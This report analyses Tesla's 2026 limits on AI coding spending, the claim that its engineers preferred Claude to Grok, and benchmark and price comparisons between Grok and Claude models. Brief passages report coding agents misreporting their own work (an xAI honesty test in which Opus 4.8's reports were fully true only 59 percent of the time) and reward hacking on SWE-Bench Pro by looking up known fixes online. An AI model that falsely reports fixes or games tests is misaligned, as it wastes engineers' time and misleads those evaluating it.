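Companies mostly tightened their rules in the second half of the year. Microsoft gave every division a token budget from July and switched its default internal model to a cheaper one from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*. Unlike Tesla's limit, a divisional budget lets one engineer spend a lot if colleagues spend little, and a manager has to decide whose work deserves the larger share.

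Apple had already cut its limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 a day, and was considering $100 for certain groups in November. It was also considering cutting the limit for staff outside engineering from $100 a day to as little as $25. Some employees said that few colleagues had come near $300. If they are right, the first cut saved little.

Not every company followed. An engineering leader at the data company Databricks said in June that its engineers still had an unlimited AI budget.

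No change to Tesla's limit had become public by early December. Shibu's article of November 6 still gives it as $200 a week and Uber's as $1,500 a month. This is weak evidence that the rules were unchanged, because the passage looks like a summary of the summer's coverage. It says Tesla informed its staff in July, but the memo went out in June.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, completed on August 14, could have changed the exemption without a new memo, because test versions of Composer arguably became "xAI products" too. Tesla has not said whether it treats them that way.

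## What Tesla's engineers preferred, and how well that is known

The claim that Tesla's engineers preferred Claude comes from four unnamed people who spoke to The Information. According to Electrek's summary, they said that Grok was not popular among Tesla's staff and that many used Claude instead. Nobody has published usage figures to check their accounts against.

The claim that Tesla's engineers preferred Claude grew stronger as other outlets retold it. Electrek first wrote that many staff were "using" Claude, while The Decoder wrote that many "prefer" it. A week later Electrek, citing the same four people, wrote that Tesla's engineers "broadly" preferred Claude for everyday development work. The headline of *Elon Musk a demandé à ses employés de passer à Grok* then stated the preference without "broadly". The mildest version, that many staff were using Claude, is the safest to rely on,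 but it is vague. Tesla employs more than 100,000 people, so "many" could mean a few hundred engineers or nearly all of them. It also leaves out how many used OpenAI's models, which Bottle Rocket offered too.

How much the four could know depends on their jobs, which the reports don't describe. Someone who helped run Bottle Rocket might have seen totals for each model, whereas an engineer would mostly know the habits of their own team. If all four came from one team, their accounts would be weaker evidence than those of four people from different parts of the company.

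The four people were also probably describing opinions that staff had formed on earlier versions of Grok. The Information published its report on July 2, US time (early on July 3 in Beijing, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home). That was six days before Grok 4.5 went on sale and eight days before the memo, and the model had been in private beta for only a few days. Electrek's article on the memo mentions the staff's preference just before it describes Grok 4.5, so readers could easily mistake it for a verdict on the new model.

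### Tesla as a test site

Tesla's engineers had better access to Grok than engineers at almost any other company. Andrew Milich, the product lead at xAI, collected their reactions to test versions of Grok and Composer and helped them troubleshoot problems. He had come to xAI from Cursor, according to the news site AllMind, so he knew the competing product well.

So the engineers who disliked Grok had probably tried it, or at least could have. But people who test unfinished software see it at its worst. Engineers who had trouble with a faulty beta in April may have gone back to Claude and not tried Grok again, so Grok's reputation inside Tesla may have been worse than the current model deserved.

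xAI had a lot to gain from these testers. A developer can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. Tesla's engineers could try Grok on the company's private code instead, then explain why an answer was wrong, which a failed test doesn't do. Milich could ask a follow-up question, have the model or the tool changed, and get the same engineer to try again. xAI could fix faults this way before paying customers met them.

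The sessions could also serve as training material, because an engineer's correction is an example of what the model should have written. No report shows that xAI used Tesla's sessions this way. Musk announced such a plan at SpaceX in August, telling staff that Grok would learn from the company's internal data and that "In a way, it will be trained on you." He also urged employees in all departments to test internal Grok tools and give feedback, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*. SpaceX did not specify which data it would use.

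Feedback from a captive group can mislead a developer, though. Say 100 engineers try a beta and 60 return to Claude within a week. Most later comments will come from the 40 who stayed and will be about faults they can tolerate, but xAI would learn the most from the 60 who left. Those who remain are also discussing the chief executive's product in front of its product lead, presumably under their own names. Some will be blunt anyway, but I expect many to soften their criticism.

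Usage figures would mislead xAI too. Test versions of its products were exempt from the weekly limit, so Tesla's engineers might use them more only to save their allowance for Claude.

Musk, at least, seems to have known that the earlier versions were weaker at coding. In March he told a conference that "Grok is currently behind in coding", according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up*.

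### SpaceX, xAI and the Pentagon

Some staff at Musk's other companies had similar doubts. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (April 22, 2026) reported that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work. Some employees at xAI itself were coding with Claude and other rival tools instead of Grok.

These sources are also anonymous, and "some" and "certain" are weaker than "many". But unlike the report about Tesla, Bloomberg's gives a reason, that Grok was less effective than rival tools, and it covers people who helped make Grok and had a strong incentive to use it. Bloomberg describes them using Claude for their own coding, not just studying it as a competitor's model. The report came eleven weeks before Grok 4.5, which the Tesla claim also predates.

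Grok was reportedly unpopular at the Pentagon too, where Musk isn't in charge. The Pentagon has a $200 million deal with xAI, but The Standard's *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* cites a source there who said many staff preferred competitors' tools. The source said people at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, preferred Claude for coding, writing and research, and generally did not use Grok. This is one person's account, but it makes it less likely that Grok's unpopularity at Tesla was just a reaction to pressure from Musk.

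On October 7, Musk announced that Grok Bot, an agent that carries out online tasks for xAI's customers, would use the best model for each job, including Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tesla Mag's *Grok Bot utilisera Claude, MidJourney et Suno*. He did not specify which jobs would go to Claude, so the announcement is weak evidence about coding.

### The evidence in Grok's favor

The clearest counterexample is Musk's statement in December 2025 that Tesla's chip designers preferred Grok to Claude Opus 4.5. In the post, which LatestLY reported, he said this was because "Grok wins when applied to logic" that was not in Opus's pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

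Chip designers use specialized languages and keep most of their work secret, so a model has probably been trained on far fewer examples of chip design than of ordinary web code. A model that does well mostly because it was trained on similar problems would plausibly lose some of its advantage in chip design.

But Musk has an interest in the answer, and the designers work for him. They may have taken his request to test Opus seriously and still guessed which result he would prefer. He then generalized from one team to all programming, saying that "software is just logic at scale". Three months later he said Grok was behind in coding, which is hard to reconcile with that remark, though the chip team could still have been right about its own work. The team's preference also doesn't contradict the four people, since many Tesla staff can use Claude while one team prefers Grok.

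The only favorable evidence about Grok 4.5 itself is Musk's comment, around its launch, that engineers at Tesla and SpaceX found it "genuinely useful". He chose which feedback to pass on. Even if it was representative, engineers could find Grok useful and still prefer Claude, and Musk did not say that the testers had switched.

### What developers elsewhere preferred

Without inside information, one would estimate Tesla engineers' preferences from surveys of other developers. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, ran two large ones in 2026. In the January survey, 18 percent of professional developers used Claude Code at work, according to JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026). JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in the May to July survey the share was 39 percent worldwide and 47 percent in the United States, and that 31 percent of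 developers worldwide used Claude Code more than any other AI coding tool.

Three smaller surveys covered different questions. For *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026*, Orosz (2026) asked readers of The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter which AI tools they loved using most. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports which coding agents respondents chose to work with. CyberMaterial's *Web Devs Fear AI Job Displacement* gives usage figures from the *State of Web Dev AI* survey of web developers.

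| Who answered, and when in 2026 | What the figures measure | Claude | Closest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 professional developers, January | Use at work | Claude Code, 18% | GitHub Copilot, 29% |
| More than 15,000 professional developers, May–July | Use at work | Claude Code, 39% | GitHub Copilot, 21% |
| 906 newsletter readers, early in the year | Tools they love most | Claude Code, 46% | Cursor, 19% |
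| 1,100 developers and other professionals, late April | Agent of choice | Claude Code, 50% | GitHub Copilot, 65% |
| 7,258 web developers, spring | Use of the model | Claude, 82.1% | ChatGPT, 88.4% |

Claude was therefore popular almost everywhere, but it did not always rank first. It did best on questions about how much developers liked a tool. In January, GitHub Copilot still had more users, but Claude Code had the highest satisfaction of any tool JetBrains measured, at 91 percent. Web developers used ChatGPT slightly more but were more likely to pay for Claude.

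The JetBrains surveys deserve the most weight because they are the largest and because the company recruited for the January one mainly through Instagram ads that did not mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or skeptics. JetBrains sells AI tools that compete with Claude Code, but it also offers Claude in its own products. Orosz's readers chose to subscribe to a software engineering newsletter. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* reprints a warning from the web survey's organizers that people who already use and care about AI were more likely to respond.

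If 47 percent of American developers used Claude Code at work, it takes little inside evidence to believe that many of Tesla's engineers used Claude. Tesla's size might make it an exception, because Orosz found Copilot ahead of Claude Code at large companies. He says this is because Microsoft is good at selling to them and they are slow to approve new tools. But Tesla had already approved Anthropic's models, so slow approval was not an obstacle there. The mild version of the four people's claim is very probably true. It is also likely that engineers "broadly" preferred Claude, but that depends much more on how much of Tesla's engineering staff the four knew about.

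None of the published figures from JetBrains, Orosz or Stack Overflow compares Claude with Grok. The web survey does, and *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports that Grok was the most disliked model. Many respondents objected on moral and political grounds, which are unrelated to the quality of Grok's code. Such objections might be rarer among people who chose to work for Musk, but nobody has asked Tesla's engineers.

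### Why engineers might have preferred Claude

The best-supported reason for preferring Claude is that it gave better results, at least compared with versions of Grok before 4.5. Bloomberg's sources gave this reason, and Musk conceded as much in March. It also fits the findings of *The 2026 AI Engineering Report*, a survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners, in which respondents ranked quality first when choosing a model, then its ability to work as an agent, then cost.

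The program around the model may also have mattered. The developer Montalenti (2026), in *It's official*, credits Claude Code's success to the combination of a well-designed tool and a powerful model. xAI's first coding agent, Grok Build, was still in early beta in July, according to *Elon Musk a demandé à ses employés de passer à Grok*. An engineer could have found Grok's code good and still preferred Claude because Claude Code was better at finding the right files or recovering from a failed test. The reports don't specify which program Tesla's staff used Claude in.

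Habit probably explains less, because developers were changing tools quickly in 2026. JetBrains found that use of OpenAI's Codex at work rose from 3 to 16 percent between January and the middle of the year, while Cursor's share fell from 18 to 12 percent. Claude Code could not have grown so fast either if habit were very strong. Still, about one in eight of Orosz's respondents used whatever model their company had set as the default, and teams that switch tools have to adapt the instructions and reusable prompts they wrote for the old one.

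Whether the memo could work depends partly on why engineers avoided Grok. If its code was worse, a better model could persuade them to switch within weeks. If they disliked the program they used it through, xAI could offer Grok through Cursor, which many of them may have known already. If they had moral objections, neither change would resolve them.

Price hardly affected these preferences, because Tesla was paying and set no weekly limit until July 6. The engineers' preference is decent evidence that Claude was the better tool for them, but weak evidence that it was worth the extra money. They could have been right to prefer Claude even if Musk was right that most of their tasks didn't need it.

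Tesla could learn more from a fairly simple trial than from the emails Musk asked for. Cursor runs both Claude and Grok, so Tesla could randomly assign real tasks to one model or the other and have engineers work in the same program without knowing which model they were using. Tesla would then record how much of the code passed review, how long engineers spent correcting it and what each finished task cost. *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools* (Orosz, 2026) describes some companies that already run side-by-side comparisons before they choose.

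## How Grok 4.5 compared with Claude at coding

Tesla has not published a trial of that kind, so any comparison has to rely on public benchmarks. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 beat Grok 4.5 on most coding tests, by margins ranging from a point or two to more than 15 points. Grok and Claude Opus 4.8 were much closer, and which one scored higher depended on the test.

### The July scores

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published on July 14, four days after Musk's memo, has the fullest set of results. SpaceXAI chose which tests to include, so the selection may favor Grok. But outside companies produced several of the scores, including Datacurve and Mercor, which supply AI developers with tests and training data, and Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models independently.

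| Test and what the model has to do | Who ran it | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.0: long programming tasks in open-source projects | Artificial Analysis, using each developer's own agent | 62.0% | 55.8% | 66.1% |
| DeepSWE 1.1: an updated version of the same test | Datacurve, using one agent for all models | 53% | 59% | 70% |
| APEX-SWE: connect systems and diagnose faults | Mercor | 51.2% | 47.3% | 54.8% |
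| SWE-Bench Pro: fix hard bugs that span several files | Each developer, for its own model | 64.7% | 69.2% | 80.4% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual: fix bugs in several programming languages | Cursor, for Grok | 78.0% | 84.4% | not given |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: complete command-line jobs | Each developer, for its own model | 83.3% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
| SWE-Marathon: complete projects that take many hours | Not stated | 29% | 26% | 24% |
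| FrontierSWE: solve problems at or beyond expert level | Public leaderboard, with Grok in xAI's own tool | 78% | 73% | 89% |
| ProgramBench: rebuild a program without seeing its code | Not stated | 57.2% | 57.1% | not given |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA: answer questions about a codebase | Not stated | 84% | 82% | 83% |

Most of the percentages are shares of tasks completed. The FrontierSWE figure is a win rate against a random baseline, and the ProgramBench figure is the share of automatic checks passed.

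Grok ran at its "high" effort setting throughout. Claude mostly ran at "max", but Opus 4.8 ran at "high" on APEX-SWE and at "extra high" on ProgramBench. Fable 5's scores include tasks that its safety filter passed to Opus 4.8, which also happens for paying customers.

Fable 5 beat Grok on six of the eight tests with scores for both. Grok beat Opus 4.8 on seven of ten tests, one of them by a tenth of a point.

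Several of these leads are too small to show clearly which model is better. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* gives Grok's APEX-SWE score a margin of error of six points either way, so the test can't reliably distinguish Grok from either Claude model. Grok did score highest of any model on the part of APEX-SWE that involves connecting systems, at 65 percent. xAI emphasized Grok's first place on SWE-Marathon, but the lead over Opus 4.8 was three points and the model card gives no margin of error.

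SWE-Bench Pro has one of the two widest gaps between Grok and Fable 5, but it is one of the less reliable tests. Its bugs come from public projects that have already fixed them, so an agent can sometimes find the fix online. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent when Cursor blocked such lookups. xAI says they were also blocked in Grok's run. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Fable 5 is probably better than Grok at this kind of work, but the 16-point gap is not a good measure of how much better.

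The model card also includes an internal xAI test of whether an agent reports its own work truthfully. Grok's reports were fully true 84 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Opus 4.8. That difference would matter to an engineer, because an agent that falsely reports a fix can waste more time than one that admits it failed. But xAI designed and ran the test itself and published only the totals. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) found that Grok 4.5 knew more than the previous version but was also more confident when it was wrong, with its hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge rising from 25 percent to 54 percent.

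### DeepSWE and the choice of agent

The 53 and 70 percent that Electrek quoted come from DeepSWE 1.1, which is probably the best single test of the models themselves. It has 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Electrek incorrectly calls the tasks real GitHub issues. Each model attempts the full set four times, without internet access. Hand-written checks test what the finished program does, so a solution can pass even if its code is very different from Datacurve's.

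Grok trailed Fable 5 by four points on version 1.0 and by 17 points, or about 19 of the 113 tasks, on version 1.1. The three strongest competitors in the model card (Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) each scored about three or four points higher on version 1.1 than on version 1.0, while Grok scored nine points lower.

In *Model Drop*, the newsletter writer handyai attributes the split to the agent program. For version 1.0, Artificial Analysis ran each model in its own developer's tool (Grok Build for Grok, Claude Code for Claude). For version 1.1, Datacurve ran every model in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple program that gives no model special help. Grok may have come to depend on the tools used in its training. The agent program probably explains most of the nine points, but changes to the benchmark itself between versions may explain some of them.

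The more relevant version for Tesla depends on which tools its engineers were using. Version 1.1 compares the models more fairly. Version 1.0, where Grok beat Opus 4.8 by six points, is closer to the experience of choosing between Grok Build and Claude Code. Someone running both models in Cursor might have got a result different from either version's.

### Fourth, ninth and last

Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4.5 fourth on its Intelligence Index on July 8, with 54 points, behind Fable 5 (60), Opus 4.8 (56) and GPT-5.5 (55). Two days later, Electrek reported that it ranked ninth on another leaderboard. Its overall score there was 76.3, and its coding score of 68.6 was the lowest shown.

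Electrek cites an "aggregate multi-domain leaderboard" without naming it. The most likely candidate is LiveBench, a public benchmark that averages scores from several subjects, including coding. Electrek writes "Claude 4.8 Opus" where Anthropic writes "Claude Opus 4.8", and LiveBench has used the same unusual word order. But Electrek then mentions LiveBench as if it were a different leaderboard, saying that the Grok family had just reached the bottom of LiveBench's top tier. This closely resembles a result from a blogger's personal coding test, published the day before. *LLM Benchmarks* (akitaonrails, 2026) gave Grok 4.5 a score of 87, which put a Grok model in "Tier A" for the first time. Electrek may have confused the name LiveBench with *LLM Benchmarks*.

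Grok 4.5 ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index and ninth on Electrek's leaderboard, and much of the difference comes from which models each ranking included. The eight models ahead of Grok on Electrek's leaderboard were four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Google. If only each company's highest-ranked model is counted, xAI ranks fourth on Electrek's leaderboard and third on the Artificial Analysis index.

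Two of OpenAI's four, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, were also too new for the July 8 ranking. Grok slipped on that index as competitors released new models. By July 17, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 57, while Grok still had 54. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were also ahead, so Grok was sixth at best, nine days after it ranked fourth.

The rankings also measured different things. Grok 4.5 came fourth on the Intelligence Index, but coding makes up only 20 percent of that index in versions 4.2 and 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis, and the rest covers office work, science and general knowledge. On Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index, Grok 4.5 came third with 76 points, one behind Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026). A day later, GPT-5.6 Sol took first place with 80,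 according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

The one-point gap on the Coding Agent Index depends heavily on the choice of agent. The index combines DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA, with each model running in its own developer's tool. With DeepSWE 1.0, a plain average of the model card's scores on those tests is about 76 for Grok and 78 for Fable 5, close to the published figures. With DeepSWE 1.1, the averages are about 73 and 79, a clear lead for Claude.

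Grok's last place in coding is the least well supported of the three placings. Electrek wrote that Grok's coding score was the lowest of any model on the board, but its caption says only that it was the lowest "shown". If the picture showed only the top of the table, Grok had the lowest coding score among the best general models, and many models further down could have scored lower. Electrek also doesn't say what the coding tasks were. LiveBench has traditionally used short, self-contained coding problems and scored agent work separately, and xAI built Grok 4.5 mainly for agent work.

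Claude also scored higher in the blogger's test, with 95 for Opus 4.8 and 94 for Fable 5 against Grok's 87. But this is one person's test, and in the same post GPT-5.5's score fell from 96 to 85 after a second look at its results, a correction larger than the gap between Grok and Claude.

Scores also depend on the effort setting. On Cursor's own benchmark, Fable 5 scored 62.1 percent at its lowest setting and 70.5 at its highest, and Opus 4.8 went from 53.1 to 62.3. Grok 4.5's score varied by only about three points. Published comparisons usually show Claude at "max", a slow and expensive setting that an engineer is unlikely to use for routine work. Claude's advantage was probably smaller at everyday settings than in the July tables.

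### The contamination of CursorBench

Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, consists of tasks from real sessions in its coding tool. Cursor finds them by tracing finished code back to the request an engineer gave an agent. It then gives a model the same request and checks the result. Some of this code is Cursor's own and has never been public, which normally prevents models from memorizing the answers.

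The protection failed for Grok 4.5 because Cursor helped train it. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to the launch announcement that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally gone into the training data.

This can raise a score in two ways. Suppose the task is to repair Cursor's settings page. If the snapshot dates from after Cursor's engineers fixed it, the training data included the answer, and the model may partly reproduce it. If the snapshot dates from before the fix, the training data still included the surrounding files, so the model may have learned where the relevant function is and how the rest of the program uses it. Other models have to work this out during the test. In either case, the score overstates how well Grok would do on code that wasn't in its training data, such as Tesla's.

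Cursor left CursorBench out of the launch comparison, removed the data from the training material for future models and began a larger update of the benchmark. Cursor said the exact effect of the contamination on the score was unclear. Electrek wrote that the contamination had inflated one of Grok's "headline coding scores", which isn't quite fair, because Cursor had kept that score out of its headline results.

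Cursor later listed Grok 4.5 on the CursorBench leaderboard, with an asterisk and the same warning. At high effort Grok scored 66.7 percent, almost the same as Fable 5 at high effort and 4.4 points above Opus 4.8 at max. On DeepSWE 1.1, where contamination is unlikely, Grok was six points below Opus 4.8. This reversal is what one would expect if the leaked code had helped Grok on CursorBench, but the tests differ in too many other ways to work out by how much. It is safest to ignore Grok 4.5's CursorBench score.

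The disclosure gives little reason to doubt the other results, because DeepSWE, APEX-SWE and Terminal-Bench don't draw on Cursor's codebase. Grok did well on all three.

### Musk's two descriptions

Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", Axios reported at the launch. Elsewhere he called it "roughly comparable to Opus 4.7, but much faster", according to AINews (2026). Opus 4.7 was the version before Opus 4.8, so the claim is more modest than it may sound.

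The model card compares Grok 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 on four coding tests, and Grok scored higher on all of them. It led by less than half a point on SWE-Bench Pro and by 22 points on DeepSWE 1.0.

"Opus-class" is still a fair description of Grok 4.5 against Opus 4.8, the version on sale at the time, if it means "in the same range". Grok was two points behind on the Intelligence Index, ahead on most of the tests xAI published, and behind on DeepSWE 1.1 and both versions of SWE-Bench. Based on the benchmarks, an engineer switching from Opus 4.8 to Grok in July had little reason to expect much worse code, especially in Grok Build. But the description went out of date within weeks, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. On August 12, Opus 5 scored 63 on the Intelligence Index as it then stood, and Grok 4.5 scored 56.

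Musk wrote on X, "In fairness, Fable is definitely better than Grok 4.5," a remark that Electrek used for its headline. In xAI's own model card, Fable 5 was ahead on six of the eight tests that covered both models, by 11 points or more on three of them. It trailed by five points on one of the other two tests and by one point on the other.

Benchmarks don't help much in judging his other point, that most tasks don't need a model that good. Their designers leave out easy tasks because a bug that every model can fix doesn't help rank the models. A 17-point gap on DeepSWE therefore doesn't mean that Grok would fail on 17 more of every 100 jobs at Tesla. The gap could be close to zero on routine work and larger on the hardest work. How much Tesla would lose by switching depends on how much of its engineers' work is routine, and nobody has published that.

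### From August to December

xAI closed much of the gap in August. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported, one point behind Fable 5 and two behind Opus 5. It did especially well on office work, where its score was statistically level with Fable 5's.

It was less competitive at coding. In September, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, published results from its own test of 21 programming tasks, each attempted three times. Opus 5 and the new Fable 5.1 each solved 92 percent, Fable 5 solved 90, Grok 4.6 solved 83, and Opus 4.8, the latest Opus model in early July, solved 79.

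Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. In early December, xAI's newest model on general sale was Grok 4.7, which Cursor and xAI trained on a larger base model. Its gap with Claude depends on the difficulty of the test. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a score of 71.0 percent on DeepSWE 1.1, up from 65.2 for Grok 4.6 and a point above Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 later scored 74.3 percent in Anthropic's own run, according to LLM Reference. Grok was therefore about three points behind Anthropic's newest model on this test, compared with 17 points behind in July.

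The gap is much wider on newer, harder tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes command-line work lasting several hours, Cursor reported 37.6 percent for Grok 4.7 and 57.9 for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic reported 66.4 for Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)* lists 11 percent for Grok 4.5 and 40 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Grok 4.5 scored 83.3 percent on version 2.1, within about a point of the leading models. Scores on an easy test tend to cluster near the top, so the July result probably hid a real difference in ability.

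The newest direct comparison is from CursorBench. These are the scores on version 4.1 at the start of December, by which time Cursor had replaced or changed many of the tasks.

| Model | At extra high effort | At max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.9% | 54.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 48.6% | not listed |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2% | 48.4% |
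| Grok 4.6 | 44.3% | not listed |

Grok 4.7's best score is about the same as that of Haiku 5.5, the smallest of these Claude models, and slightly below the 50.0 that Opus 5.5 scored at medium effort. Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads the table with 65.4. Cursor cautions that small differences may be noise, but the gap between Grok 4.7 and Fable 5.2 at the same setting is larger than that, at ten points.

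This test is no longer independent, because SpaceX, which makes Grok, has owned Cursor since August. It renamed Cursor's coding tool Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). If anything, the change in ownership makes the result more convincing, because SpaceX has a strong incentive to publish a table in which Grok does well.

Grok's results are better in hardware. On EEBench, a test of circuit and chip design, Grok 4.7 scored 64.0 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 56.4 percent. This gives some support to Musk's claim that Tesla's chip designers preferred Grok, although he was describing a much earlier version.

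On November 10 someone on X asked Musk how the unreleased Grok 4.8 compared with Opus 5.5. "Not as good. Opus 5.5 is a masterpiece," he replied, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). This went further than his July concession that Grok was behind Anthropic's top tier, because Opus 5.5 belongs to the tier below, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday coding. He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 in two or three months. On December 6 Grok 4.8 was still not on general release, and xAI had published no benchmark scores for it, according to Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026).

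## What Grok and Claude cost, and when the cheaper model saves money

Musk's reason for the switch was cost, and in July 2026 Grok 4.5 was cheaper to use than Anthropic's best models. On one benchmark, Grok's output cost about a seventeenth as much as Claude Opus 4.8's, but for whole coding tasks Grok cost closer to a third as much. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting scored higher than the newest Grok and cost less than a fifth as much per task.

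### List prices in July 2026

xAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.5, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8, Axios reported. Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to Emergent's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing*, a software company's guide for buyers. The table also gives the lower rate for repeated text, known as cached input.

| Price per million tokens, July 2026 | New input | Cached input | Output |
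|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $2 | $0.50 | $6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |

Cached input cost the same for Grok 4.5 as for Opus 4.8, because xAI took 75 percent off its normal input price and Anthropic took 90 percent off. This matters a lot for coding agents, whose input is mostly repeated text. However, Anthropic charged extra to store the text in the cache ($6.25 per million tokens for Opus 4.8).

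Grok requests above 200,000 tokens cost double, at $4 and $12. handyai warned that long agent jobs, the work xAI was selling the model for, were the most likely to reach that threshold. Cursor charged $4 and $18 for a faster version. xAI also offered some free use of Grok 4.5 during its launch period. Nobody has reported which of these rates, if any, applied to Tesla.

Grok was also not the cheapest model on the market. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, due for general release the day before the memo, cost less for input, at $1, and the same for output, at $6. If the memo did compare Grok with "competitors" in general, the comparison was too broad.

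### Cheaper tokens, and fewer of them

In announcing the model it had trained with Cursor, xAI reported that Grok 4.5 wrote 15,954 output tokens on an average SWE-Bench Pro task, a hard bug fix, and that Opus 4.8 wrote 67,020. At list prices the output cost

- Grok 4.5: 15,954 × $6 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.10
- Opus 4.8: 67,020 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $1.68

Claude's output cost 17.5 times as much per task as Grok's. Each output token cost about 4.2 times as much, and Claude used 4.2 times as many, so price and token count contributed equally to the difference. At Anthropic's prices, Grok's output would have cost only about $0.40 per task.

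xAI chose a flattering comparison, though. It ran Opus 4.8 at "max" effort, where the model writes the most. In later tests by Artificial Analysis, Opus 4.8 used about half as many tokens at its "high" setting as at "max", and its score fell by four points. An engineer who left Claude on an everyday setting would have seen a smaller gap.

### Why input narrows the gap

Output accounts for only part of what an agent costs to run. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the agent's constant rereading of its conversation, along with failures and retries, affects the cost far more than the price per token does.

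The hypothetical 40-call job from the start of this account shows why. Only 88,000 of its 1.96 million input tokens were new. The other 1.87 million were repeats, for which both companies charged $0.50 per million if the cache worked perfectly. The table adds the output costs from SWE-Bench Pro.

| Invented job at July prices | Input | Output | Total (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 calls | $1.49 | $1.68 | $3.16 |
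| Grok 4.5, 40 calls | $1.11 | $0.10 | $1.21 |
| Grok 4.5, 20 calls | $0.36 | $0.10 | $0.46 |

With the same number of calls, Grok is 2.6 times cheaper, not 17.5 times. If Grok needs only half as many calls, it is 6.9 times cheaper, because halving the calls removes about two-thirds of the input cost. xAI said Grok solved tasks in under half the steps of comparable models. If that held on Tesla's code, the reduction in steps was worth more than the list-price discount.

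Measured costs show the same pattern. On its Coding Agent Index in July, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 used 1.9 million tokens and cost $2.49 per task, while Fable 5 used 7.2 million and cost $11.80. (Its article also gives Grok's cost as $2.59.) That is about $1.31 per million tokens for Grok and $1.64 for Fable 5. Averaged across all token types, Grok's tokens were only a fifth cheaper, even though its list prices for new input and output were 80 to 88 percent lower. Fable 5 cost 4.7 times as much per task, and nearly all of the saving with Grok came from using fewer tokens.

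### What $200 would buy

The most widely repeated costs are lower than these. Electrek reported costs of roughly $0.13 per task for Grok 4.5 and $1.57 for Fable 5, based on the unnamed leaderboard that ranked Grok ninth. At those rates, Tesla's weekly limit of $200 would pay for about 1,540 tasks with Grok 4.5 or 127 with Fable 5.

Those tasks must be small. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is mostly not about coding, Grok cost $0.31 per task at launch. Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task on the same index, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

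| Source of the costs | Grok 4.5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 ÷ Grok | Tasks for $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrek's unnamed leaderboard | $0.13 | $1.57 | 12 | 1,540 or 127 |
| Intelligence Index, general tasks | $0.31 | $2.75 | 9 | 645 or 73 |
| Coding Agent Index, July | $2.49 | $11.80 | 4.7 | 80 or 17 |

The Coding Agent Index is the closest of these to what Tesla's software engineers do, though a task at Tesla could easily be even bigger.

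If Grok use counted toward the $200 weekly limit, the choice of measure affects who could have stayed under it by switching. By Electrek's figures, someone spending up to about $2,400 a week on Fable 5 could have moved all their work to Grok and stayed within the limit. By the coding figures, that maximum falls to about $950, well below what Tesla's heaviest users reportedly spent.

### When the better model pays for itself

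Musk's case for Grok was that "most tasks don't require Fable-level capability". Anthropic assumes the same when it recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday coding, so the premise is not very controversial. But whether the cheaper model saves money depends on what happens when it fails.

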